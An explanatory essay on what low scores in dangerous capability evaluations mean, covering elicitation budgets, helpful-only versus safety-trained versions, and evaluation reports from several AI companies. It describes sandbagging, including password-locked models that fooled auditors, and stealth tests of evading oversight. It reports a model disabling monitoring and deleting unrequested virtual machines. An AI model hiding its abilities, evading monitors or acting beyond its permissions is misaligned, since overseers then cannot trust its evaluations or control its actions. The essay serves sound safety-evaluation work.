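# Testing whether an AI model lacks a safety-relevant capability or the test failed to bring it out

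## What a low score on a capability test can mean

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that could lead to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or getting round the people who oversee it. AI companies and government institutes run them before a model's release, and several companies tie their safety precautions to the results. A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. Once evaluators have checked that a model did not use a shortcut to break into a test network, they know it can break into at least that network. A low score can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that it can but the test did not bring the ability out.

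In a hypothetical test, a team gives a model 50 hard security tasks. Each task requires the model to retrieve a hidden string of text from inside a deliberately vulnerable network. The model types commands and runs programs through a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It gets one attempt per task and solves 6 of the 50 (12%). The team then has to report whether the model can hack.

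*Capability* is what a model can do when someone has set it up well and it tries. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do when left to choose, and it is tested quite differently. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios. This measures how often they misbehaved, so the remaining scenarios don't show that they are unable to. *Elicitation* is any method of getting a model to show an ability it has, whether by prompts, tools, more computation or training. All three affect the team's 12% score, which doesn't show how much each contributed.

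What a low score means also depends on which model the team tested, because a company makes several while building one product. A *base model* has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. A *safety-trained model* has been further trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, which includes refusing harmful requests. The released version is usually a safety-trained model. A *helpful-only model* has been trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones, and has its own faults as a test subject. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training, so one product name can cover many checkpoints. *Safeguards* are the filters, classifiers and account checks that a company places around a model, and they can block a security task that the model would otherwise have carried out.

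### Six explanations for the 12%

The model may lack the ability. In that case, it does not know how to get from one weakness in the network to the next, and no wording of the prompt will supply that knowledge. Its failed runs should look like the work of a beginner who is trying, with plausible first steps followed by confusion at about the same point each time.

A low score can also mean that the runs broke. A tool may have crashed, a time limit may have cut the work short, or the scoring script may have required an answer format that the prompt didn't specify. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty answer parsing as reasons not to infer a lack of capability from a single failed item, and recommends looking for consistent behaviour over groups of similar items. This protects against bad luck on one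 task, but not against a bug that affects the whole group. Broken runs tend to cluster by component (every task that needs the same crashed tool) rather than by difficulty, and a model already known to have the skill will fail on the same tasks.

The set-up may have been inadequate for the task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. The number of attempts also matters a great deal. The invented team allowed only one attempt, whereas Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes cyber tests in which the model got between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. The testers counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

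A *refusal* is when a model declines to do something, whether or not it could. Most refusals are easy to spot in a transcript, and they depend more on how harmful a request seems than on how difficult it is, so the same skill should score higher in a harmless setting. People still confuse refusal with inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It lists training that enforces refusal as an example under the claim that a system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The example does not fit the claim, because the capability would remain if the refusal training were undone. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out that someone who gets hold of a model's weights may be able to remove whatever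 safeguards its developer trained into it.

A model may also score low because it gives up early. For example, it might try two obvious attacks, report that the network appears secure, and stop with most of its allowance unused. This need not depend on the subject being dangerous. The model should also give up early on long, dull, harmless tasks, and an instruction to keep going until the allowance runs out should raise its score.

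The last explanation is *sandbagging*, in which a model scores below its ability in a way that conceals the ability. A model may work out what the test is for and fail deliberately, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge and only hide it. Training against refusals may remove the explicit ones and leave hidden underperformance in their place. A dishonest developer may train a model to fail the tests. In these cases, any intent belongs to whoever trained the model, and a tester who looks only for scheming in the model's written reasoning could miss the sandbagging.

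If one of these explanations were the whole story, repeating the test in different ways should give roughly the following.

| Explanation | More attempts and better tools | Same skill in a harmless setting | Brief training on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability absent | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Broken runs | Little change until someone repairs the fault | Little change if the fault remains | Little change if the fault remains |
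| Poor set-up | Score climbs with effort | Little change | Often rises |
| Refusal | Little change | Rises sharply | Rises if the training also teaches compliance |
| Half-hearted effort | Rises if the instructions press for full use of the allowance | Little change | Usually rises |
| Sandbagging | May not move | Rises if the model no longer connects the task with the tested ability | Often rises sharply |

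A low score can have more than one cause at once. A team that repairs a crashing tool may find that the crash was hiding a refusal a few steps later. Sandbagging can also be made to look like a real lack of capability. Taylor and colleagues, working at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, had a red team prepare five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team that did not know which models these were spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three normal models as sandbaggers. The hardest sandbaggers to catch were models that the red team had trained to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model.

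This was a contest against people trying to fool the testers, with few models and a single blue team, so its results can't be used to estimate the error rate of ordinary evaluations. They are still a reason to doubt that someone can diagnose a low score by reading transcripts.

### Absent relative to what

Even after the team rules out bugs and refusals, a low score doesn't prove that the capability is absent. Somebody with more money, better tools or a cleverer prompt might get a higher score from the same model, and no team can try everything. A claim that the capability is absent therefore has a definite meaning only if the team gives two numbers, how much effort went into elicitation and what score would have counted as having the capability.

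Write $M$ for the model, $T$ for the set of tasks, and $e$ for an elicitation method, meaning a complete recipe of prompts, tools, attempts and training. $S(M,T,e)$ is the score that the recipe produces. The *elicitation budget* $B$ covers the data, computation, expertise and time that the recipe may use. The best score available within the budget is

$$S^{*}(M,T;B) \;=\; \max_{e\,:\;\mathrm{cost}(e)\,\le\, B} S(M,T,e)$$

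and the capability is absent, relative to $B$ and a threshold $\tau$ that the team fixed before the experiment, when

$$S^{*}(M,T;B) \;<\; \tau .$$

Fixing $\tau$ beforehand matters because a team that has just seen a score of 43% will find it easy to believe that the threshold was always 50%.

We return to the security tasks, with some invented details. The model solves 6 of the 50 tasks every time. It succeeds in 2% of attempts on another 24, and never solves the remaining 20. Each attempt costs $2, and the team has set $\tau$ at 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that money buys only more attempts.

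With a budget of $100 the team gets one attempt per task. The expected number solved is $6 + 24 \times 0.02 \approx 6.5$, or about 13%, so the model counts as unable. With $20,000 it gets 200 attempts per task. The chance of at least one success on a 2% task is then $1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$, the expected number solved is $6 + 24 \times 0.98 \approx 29.6$, and the score is about 59%. The model counts as able. Nobody has changed a single weight. (At 50 attempts per task the score would be the 43% mentioned above.)

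The calculation assumes that whoever runs the model can tell a success from a failure. This is usually true in hacking, where attackers can see whether they got in. Having 200 candidate answers is much less useful for a laboratory procedure that nobody has tested.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies tasks similarly, by the model's chance of solving them under a fixed computational budget. A task is effectively impossible if that chance is below a vanishingly small bound $\epsilon$, reliably solvable if it is above a chosen level $\delta$, and uncertain in between. The 24 tasks at 2% are in the uncertain band. A test with one attempt per task can hardly distinguish them from the 20 impossible ones.

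Raising $B$ only adds recipes to the list, so $S^{*}$ can rise with the budget but never fall. A larger budget can therefore overturn a finding of "unable" but not a finding of "able." The team never learns $S^{*}$ itself, only the score of the best recipe it tried, which cannot exceed $S^{*}$ except through a lucky run. A large enough budget allows training that teaches the model something new, so the list of allowed recipes has to exclude such training.

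*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability by average performance rather than the best case. A model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. This is a sensible measure of what ordinary users will get, but it is wrong for a dangerous ability, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The paper also calls a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The blue team's experience shows why that distinction is awkward for safety testing. Prompting did not reliably restore the sandbagging models' scores, while training on a single correct demonstration restored them fully. A tester who classed an ability as absent whenever prompting failed to bring it out would have wrongly cleared those models.

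For misuse, the natural choice of $B$ is the budget of the people one is worried about, which may be larger than the tester's. In its framework, Google DeepMind accepts that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it does, and so calls for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for automated AI research, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder at that than Google. This is a reasonable way to choose $B$, and it gives a different value for each kind of harm.

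### What hangs on the answer

Companies cite the absence of a dangerous capability as a reason to release a model. Safety researchers call the claim that a system is safe because it could not do the harmful thing an *inability argument*. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) requires that the model be unable to do it even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first safety cases for advanced models to rest on inability arguments, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were already relying on them more than on anything else.

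Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness are a good example, because failure on them is itself the reassuring evidence. The tests address the risk of *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of one's own deployment. In one challenge, the model's task needs a long output but its settings allow only very short ones, so it has to detect the limit and edit its own configuration. Stealth is the ability to get past basic oversight. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support tickets under rules that slow it down, while a separate system makes occasional checks. To score high, the model has to work out when it can break the rules without penalty.

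Laid out in steps, the argument for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 goes like this:

1. The important ways for a misaligned model to cause severe harm are sabotage of code, of research and of decisions.
2. All of these need at least basic situational awareness, and stealth at the level of top humans.
3. A model with those abilities would solve the challenges if it used them.
4. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.
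5. **The elicitation premise:** the test brought out the best the model can do. The harness worked, the attempts were enough, and the model neither refused nor held back.
6. The released model has no more of these abilities than the version in the test, and will not gain them while in use.

It follows that the model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind calls this line of testing exploratory and set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for it, but the company still relied on the conclusion. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro has a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind nevertheless judged severe harm very unlikely, reasoning that the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness. If premise 5 is false, the test results no longer support that judgment.

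To support premise 5, the company gave the model 50 attempts and a harness that prompts it to reason step by step and reflect on its plans. That is a substantial effort, but the standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) also requires that the model still fail after fine-tuning on the tasks, and that there be reason to think fine-tuning reliably brings the ability out.

This premise is especially hard to rely on when the concern is scheming. An inability argument assumes, for the sake of argument, that the model has bad intentions and asks what it could then achieve. Such a model would have a motive to do badly on a test of stealth. One can reply that feigning weakness convincingly takes stealth and awareness, so a model that lacked both could not have faked its score. This reply has some force for weak models, but hiding an ability in a test is probably easier than sabotaging a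 company's research unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models could already adjust their performance to resemble that of a less capable system.

One of the scores also looks odd. Gemini 3 Pro was stronger than the Gemini 2.5 series in most respects, solving 11 of 12 hard security challenges where its predecessors solved 6, but it did much worse than they did on a stealth challenge called Oversight Pattern. Because the newer model is generally stronger, a reviewer might suspect a poor fit between harness and model, a refusal, or a change in what the model is inclined to do before suspecting missing ability. Nothing suggests sandbagging in particular, but a reviewer would want to see the transcripts before counting that score towards step 4.

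Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including the one with the output limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, and the company ran these tests in Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on a problem. It is hard to tell from the published figures how much of the gain came from new training and how much from the extra computation. More computation doesn't always raise scores, either. On the security tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the testers took its cost into account. Stealth scores stayed close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, and performance on the other awareness challenges was inconsistent. The company concluded that the model remained below the alert threshold.

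The threshold itself can also be unclear. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's framework made stealth and situational awareness a formal "tracked capability level". A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that this criterion is vague and that it is unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model meets it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what $\tau$ is in the formula.

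Google DeepMind no longer claims that its newest model clearly lacks the capabilities for stealth and situational awareness. The summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company cannot rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the stealth and situational awareness level. Once a model reaches that level, the framework requires periodic assessments of the remaining risk, which may consider the model's propensities and the defences around it. The process is shorter for models that test below every level. The framework deems their risk acceptable because they "should not possess the capabilities" needed for severe harm. If poor elicitation produced the low score, outside testers and monitoring after release have to catch the mistake.

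## Choosing the model version to test

Results from testing one version of a model may not apply to others. Suppose a team tests a released assistant with its safeguards in place, and it refuses to write malicious code. The team then has a fair idea of what a casual user could get from the assistant, but very little idea of what someone could do after stealing the weights. The team therefore has to decide whose abilities it wants to assess before it requests a version.

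| Question | Version to test | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| What could a thief, or a user who gets past the safeguards, do with the model? | Helpful-only version | Safeguards off, further training allowed |
| What can an ordinary user do? | Released model | Safeguards on, as that user meets them |
| What could an agent working inside the company do? | Version deployed internally | Its real harness and permissions |
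| What might the next release be able to do? | Latest checkpoint | Repeated as training continues |
| Did safety training remove an ability or only cover it? | Matched set of versions from one training run | Same tasks, harness and computation for each |

A thief can train the stolen model further, so a test that simulates theft has to include further training. A user who gets past the refusals through the ordinary interface can't do that, unless the company sells a fine-tuning service. A test with further training overstates what this user could do, but overstating is the safer error for a team that hopes to conclude the ability is absent.

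"Ordinary user" is also ambiguous, because companies now offer the same model with different safeguards to different people. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, describes a programme that lets security professionals apply for models with fewer safeguards. The question about users therefore has a separate answer for each configuration.

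An agent inside the company may hold passwords, read the source code and work unsupervised for days. Testing the same weights in a chat window leaves out these conditions. However, the internal version can still refuse. If it refuses an instruction to sabotage a codebase, the team learns about its propensity. To find out whether it could have carried out the sabotage, the team would need to test a helpful-only version in a copy of the same harness.

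Results for a released model also go out of date quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's jump on the situational awareness challenges came only three months after the report on Gemini 3 Pro. Testing the latest checkpoint gives earlier warning, but a low score halfway through training is weak evidence about the finished model, because the checkpoint may not yet have learned to use its tools properly.

### Comparing matched versions

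Suppose a team has 200 security tasks and access to two versions of one model. Both started from the same checkpoint and had the same training in coding and tool use. The company then trained one to refuse harmful requests and the other to comply with everything. The team can also switch the safeguards on and off. Every version gets the same harness and ten attempts at each task, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The results below are invented.

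| Version | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 62% | 20% |
| Safety-trained | 30% | 12% |

Customers get the safety-trained model with safeguards on, which scores 12%. To find out why the score is so low, the team changes one thing at a time. Switching off the safeguards raises it from 12% to 30%, so the safeguards account for 18 points. Replacing the safety-trained model with the helpful-only one, with safeguards still off, raises it to 62%, so safety training accounts for another 32. Writing $S_H$ and $S_A$ for the scores of the helpful-only and safety-trained models without safeguards, and $S_{A+G}$ for the safety-trained model with them,

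$$S_H - S_{A+G} \;=\; \underbrace{(S_H - S_A)}_{\text{safety training: } 32} \;+\; \underbrace{(S_A - S_{A+G})}_{\text{safeguards: } 18} \;=\; 50 .$$

How the 50 points divide between safety training and safeguards depends on which is added first, because the two layers stop many of the same tasks. If the team had started by putting safeguards around the helpful-only model, the safeguards would have removed 42 points and safety training only 8 more. For estimating how much protection remains when one layer fails, the relevant figure is the 32 points from safety training alone if the filters fail, or the 42 points from the safeguards alone if users talk the model out of refusing.

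The four scores also give a rough check on whether the layers fail together. With safety training alone, the model keeps 30/62 of the helpful-only model's score, and with the safeguards alone it keeps 20/62. If the two layers worked independently, the protected model would score $62\% \times \tfrac{30}{62} \times \tfrac{20}{62} \approx 9.7\%$. It scores 12%, so a task that gets past one layer is slightly more likely than average to get past the other. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests, so that the two don't fail on the same requests.

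The team still needs to find out whether safety training removed the ability or only hid it, so it writes a harmless version of each task, such as a puzzle with the same flaw but no victim. The helpful-only model solves 128 of the 200 harmless versions (64%) and the safety-trained model solves 126 (63%), so the safety-trained model evidently still has the skill. If it had solved only 80, the team would suspect that training had removed some of its ability.

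The size of the loss the team can rule out depends on how many tasks only one version solves. Suppose that, out of 200 twins, the helpful-only model alone solves 14 and the safety-trained model alone solves 12. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{14+12}/200 \approx 2.5$ points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to +6 points. The team can rule out a loss of 20 points but not a loss of 5.

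Harmless twins work better for testing skills than facts. If a developer removes specific dangerous knowledge, a twin that doesn't need that knowledge won't reveal the change. The team then learns more by training the safety-trained version further and seeing how readily the ability returns.

The helpful-only version can differ from the release in several ways besides safety training, most likely in age. If the company made it from a checkpoint six weeks older than the release, it might score 50% instead of 62%, and the effect of safety training would appear to be 20 points instead of 32. The harmless twins can help reveal this as well, because an older version should also score lower on them.

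Computation is hard to hold fixed because a model that refuses in its first sentence uses almost none of its allowance. The team should give every version the same allowance and record how much each one used. The harness can also favour one version, if engineers spent months adjusting it to the safety-trained model. The team should use a single harness to work out what caused a difference between versions, but to claim that a capability is absent, it should give each version the best harness it can find for that version within the elicitation budget.

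### The case for reporting both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results from tests run both before and after mitigations, in which they include refusal training as well as filters. A test before mitigations estimates the harm that someone with unrestricted access could do. Testing afterwards gives only a lower bound on what a user of the restricted product can do, because testers can't try every way around the restrictions.

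They work through the combinations of dangerous ability and reliable refusal. A model with no dangerous ability that refuses reliably is probably safe to release, even with open weights. If it has no dangerous ability but refuses unreliably, the company can still release it, but knows that its refusal training would not hold for a more capable successor. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be acceptable behind an interface, if the company protects the weights and is very careful about offering fine-tuning. A dangerous model that refuses unreliably needs stronger protection before any release. Someone who sees only the finished product's refusals can't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one that refuses reliably.

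The authors had no access to unrestricted versions of the four commercial models they studied, so they gave the released models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded innocuously enough that the models almost never refused. They treated the scores as a lower bound on what unrestricted versions would know. They then measured compliance on 39 questions that a classifier had marked as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe questions and the other three models with 10–15%.

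The verdict on GPT-4o depends on the accuracy cut-off. At 60%, the authors would require stronger mitigations for GPT-4o before any deployment, while o1 might be acceptable behind an interface. At 80%, all four models might be deployable. The authors offered these figures only as an illustration, and the models are long out of date.

Measuring how well the released model refuses is useful even when the unrestricted model seems unable to do the harmful thing. A low score from the unrestricted model supports an inability argument only if the elicitation was good enough, and if it wasn't, the company has to rely on the refusals. Bowen and colleagues add that refusal rates show whether the company's methods are ready for the next, more capable model. That is a good reason to collect the results, but it doesn't show that today's release needs them, since one sound argument for safety may be enough.

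Another problem with the proposal is that a "before" model may not exist. When developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, as they often do, no checkpoint has the finished model's full skills without its refusals, so the company has to make a separate helpful-only version. The authors say this version should refuse nothing and do at least as well as the finished model on uncontroversial tasks.

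Companies should report how well their version meets both conditions, because readers can learn little from the label alone. In published evaluations surveyed in early 2025, Anthropic described its test model as "low-refusal" without making clear how often it refused. Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the finished products.

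If a company reports only the two ends, readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from training and how much from safeguards. In the invented example, a company that followed the proposal would publish 62% and 12%, but an outsider who wants to know what happens if the filters fail also needs the 30% figure.

### How the gap grew with model size

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can make an unrestricted version themselves instead of waiting for a company to supply one. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama 3 models and compared each unrestricted version with its original. This paper and the reporting proposal both came from researchers at FAR.AI, some of whom worked on both.

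Their measure, "effective dangerous capability", is the product of two scores. The first is accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The questions are mostly harmless, and the researchers counted the letter from A to D that the model rated most probable as its answer, so they got an answer even if the model would have refused. The second score is compliance, the share of 283 openly harmful biology questions that the model answered, as judged by another language model. The safety gap is the difference between the product before the researchers removed the refusal training and the product afterward.

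The tests covered five model sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the refusal training hardly affected accuracy, but it raised compliance with the harmful questions from typically under 5% to as much as 95%.

A simplified calculation shows why the gap widens. Suppose compliance is 5% before and 95% after at every size. The smallest model's score rises from $0.55 \times 0.05 \approx 0.03$ to $0.55 \times 0.95 \approx 0.52$, and the largest model's from $0.85 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$ to $0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$. Someone who tested only the originals might conclude from scores of 0.03 and 0.04 that the larger model was no more dangerous. The originals' measured scores were also below 0.05, except that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied far more often than the rest.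 The gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

The two versions at each size are closely matched because they come from the same weights. Comparisons between sizes are less reliable because the five models belong to three releases (Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so their safety training may have differed. The 70-billion-parameter exception is the only model from 3.3. The researchers' hardware also couldn't run their standard procedure on the largest model, so they used a separate procedure on a compressed copy and could apply only one of their two removal methods.

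The product probably overestimates the real danger because it assumes that a model's harmful answers are as good as its multiple-choice knowledge, which the authors acknowledge may not be true. One removal method also lowered the models' scores on ordinary trivia by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while the other method made little difference. Multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal this damage, so anyone who makes a helpful-only version should also check its open-ended answers.

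In other ways, the study may have brought out too little. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs* (2025), which summarizes the work, notes that the training sets are small and may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities. The models studied also had fairly simple refusal training, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for models built to resist tampering. The evidence is strong that this older kind of refusal training hid knowledge without removing it, but weaker on how much practical help an attacker would gain.

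### What Anthropic and OpenAI have tested

Anthropic has used a helpful-only version, which had reduced harmlessness training, to test whether its models could run an online influence campaign. It chose this version to measure raw capability rather than how well the safeguards worked. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes the test, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. The model works in a harness with simulated social media tools and has to carry out a whole campaign despite moderators and opponents. One scenario is a voter suppression campaign that poses as a grassroots movement.

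In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. Of the two results, the helpful-only one supports a claim of inability. Anthropic had updated the test by then, so a comparison with the Mythos Preview results would involve different tests as well as different models.

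Anthropic has also checked several versions together. For Claude Opus 4.6, it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous capability tests of the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*). Another Claude model graded the transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Sampling all these versions can reveal a problem in any of them, but the rates need to be broken down by version. Otherwise, a helpful-only snapshot that rarely refuses would lower the average and make the final model's refusals look less common than they are.

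OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 address several of the questions in the first table. For disallowed content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), the company tested the safety-trained models without its full production safeguards, so the results correspond to the 30% in the invented example. To forecast behavior in ordinary use, it had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. This estimate is also for the model alone, so users should see fewer such replies once the safeguards are applied.

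OpenAI reports two scores for each model on one of its biology tests, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The first is the model's actual score, and the second counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% on the first and 83.8% on the second, on either side of the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. Counting refusals as correct is suitably cautious, but it assumes the model knew every answer it withheld. OpenAI could have measured how many it knew by testing a helpful-only version.

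SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, did get such a version, or something close to one. It tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI calls a "railfree" version, with the biological content filters off. For four tests of expert knowledge, OpenAI reports only the strongest configuration's score and doesn't name the version, so readers can't work out how much the refusal training mattered. On a test of reproducing biological AI models from published papers, the railfree version reached 85% and the older GPT-5.5 reached 82%. OpenAI doesn't say alongside these figures whether that GPT-5.5 was also railfree. If it wasn't, some of the 3-point difference may come from the missing refusals rather than new ability.

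For cyber attacks, OpenAI tested Sol and extended the conclusion to the smaller models, Terra and Luna. It gave Sol a great deal of computation to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-protected software, and Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity. Terra and Luna do worse on simpler security tests, so OpenAI concluded that they couldn't reach its highest risk level either. This saves a lot of testing and is reasonable if Sol is the strongest at everything that matters here, but that needs checking in each field. For example, Terra scored highest of the three on the 60 laboratory questions once refusals counted as correct, though with so few questions the difference could easily be noise.

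OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue real internal coding sessions from the same early points, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, more often than GPT-5.5 did, although such actions remained rare. Monitoring of Sol's actual use inside the company showed increases of similar size. The test measured Sol's propensity to take these actions, not how much damage it could do if it tried.

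### What each choice costs

Bowen and colleagues accept that making a helpful-only model specially for testing adds security risks, and they recommend strict limits on access. The added risk depends on who might get hold of the model. A thief with the skill to train models gains little by stealing the helpful-only weights instead of the released model's, because Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusal training takes relatively little computation. An employee or intruder who can only type prompts gains much more, because the released model would have refused those prompts. Companies therefore need to control who can send prompts to the helpful-only version as well as who can copy its files. Deleting it after the tests would be safer still, but then nobody could retest it when a better elicitation method appears.

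The model also has to be trained and checked, usually while the company is hurrying towards a release. The company may be tempted to make one helpful-only version early and test nothing later, which leaves the last weeks of training out of the result. Outside researchers face a harder limit in computing power. FAR.AI's eight high-end processors weren't enough to put the largest Llama model through its standard procedure.

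Even a well-made helpful-only version differs from the released model. The extra training can change its skills and how it works, so a low score may be a result of that training. Testing the released model with its safeguards on avoids this problem, but a change to the safeguards can quickly make the result obsolete. OpenAI estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. A score obtained with the earlier safeguards would give a poor idea of what users can do now.

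Testing an internal agent with its real permissions can cause damage. During ordinary work at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete. It picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. A simulation avoids such accidents but never exactly matches real use. When OpenAI showed a model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

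Testing the latest checkpoint means repeating the work as training continues, and old scores become hard to compare with new ones. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. A team should store the exact checkpoint, safeguard settings and harness version with every score. Otherwise, if a later test gives a different result, the team won't know whether the model's ability changed or only the set-up.

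## What goes wrong when only the most aligned model is tested

Making and guarding a helpful-only version is expensive, so a team may be tempted to test only the released model. This is usually the *most aligned model* available, meaning the version trained most to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's values. Its score on a dangerous task depends on both whether it can do the task and whether it tries.

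Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in a test but attempts only 30% of them, chosen without regard to difficulty. It solves $0.60 \times 0.30 = 18\%$, the same score as a model that attempts every task but can do only 18% of them. If the threshold is 50%, only the first model has the dangerous capability, but the scores don't show this.

Giving the model more attempts helps only if its refusals are random. If the model has an independent 30% chance of seriously trying a task on each attempt, it has a $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$ chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. But if it refuses the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, more attempts don't help with those tasks.

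Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares scores from successive checkpoints on about 200 tasks and identifies eight on which a later checkpoint did clearly worse than an earlier one. Five of the eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. On three of those five, the later safety-trained checkpoints scored low because they often refused, while the helpful-only checkpoint did not refuse and scored highly. Someone who tested only the later safety-trained checkpoints could have mistaken those refusals for inability. Anthropic guarded against this by including every checkpoint's scores in its capability assessment. The comparison can still miss a refusal present from the start, because the score then never declines.

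### Why dividing by the attempt rate does not repair the score

The team could divide the score by the share of tasks the model attempted. In the example above, this gives the right answer (18% divided by 30% is 60%) because the model chose its tasks without regard to difficulty. Suppose instead that the test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and the model is more willing to try the easy ones.

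| Tasks | Number | Chance of success if the model tries | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Hard | 50 | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 60% on average | 30 | 21 |

The model attempts 30% of the tasks and scores 21% on the whole test. Dividing the score by the attempt rate gives 70%, but the model's true ability is 60%. This estimate is too high because the model attempts two easy tasks for every hard one, while the test has equal numbers of each.

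In general, let $a_i$ be the chance that the model solves task $i$ if it tries, and $w_i$ the chance that it tries. With bars for averages over all the tasks, the expected score is

$$S \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i w_i \;=\; \bar a\,\bar w + \mathrm{cov}(a,w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{S}{\bar w} \;=\; \bar a + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,w)}{\bar w}.$$

Here the covariance is 0.03, and dividing it by 0.30 gives the 10 points of error. The error can also be in the other direction. If the easy tasks sound more harmful, the model might attempt 10 of them and 20 of the hard ones. It would then solve 15 of those 30, and the corrected figure would be 50%.

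A team that knows the difficulty of each task from another source, such as how long human experts take, can get a more accurate estimate by correcting the score separately for each difficulty group. In the table, this gives 90% for the easy tasks and 30% for the hard ones, which average to the true 60%. But the method assumes that the refused tasks in each group resemble the attempted ones. It also leaves small samples, which make the estimates imprecise. For example, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the model refuses every task in a group, the method can't estimate a rate for that group.

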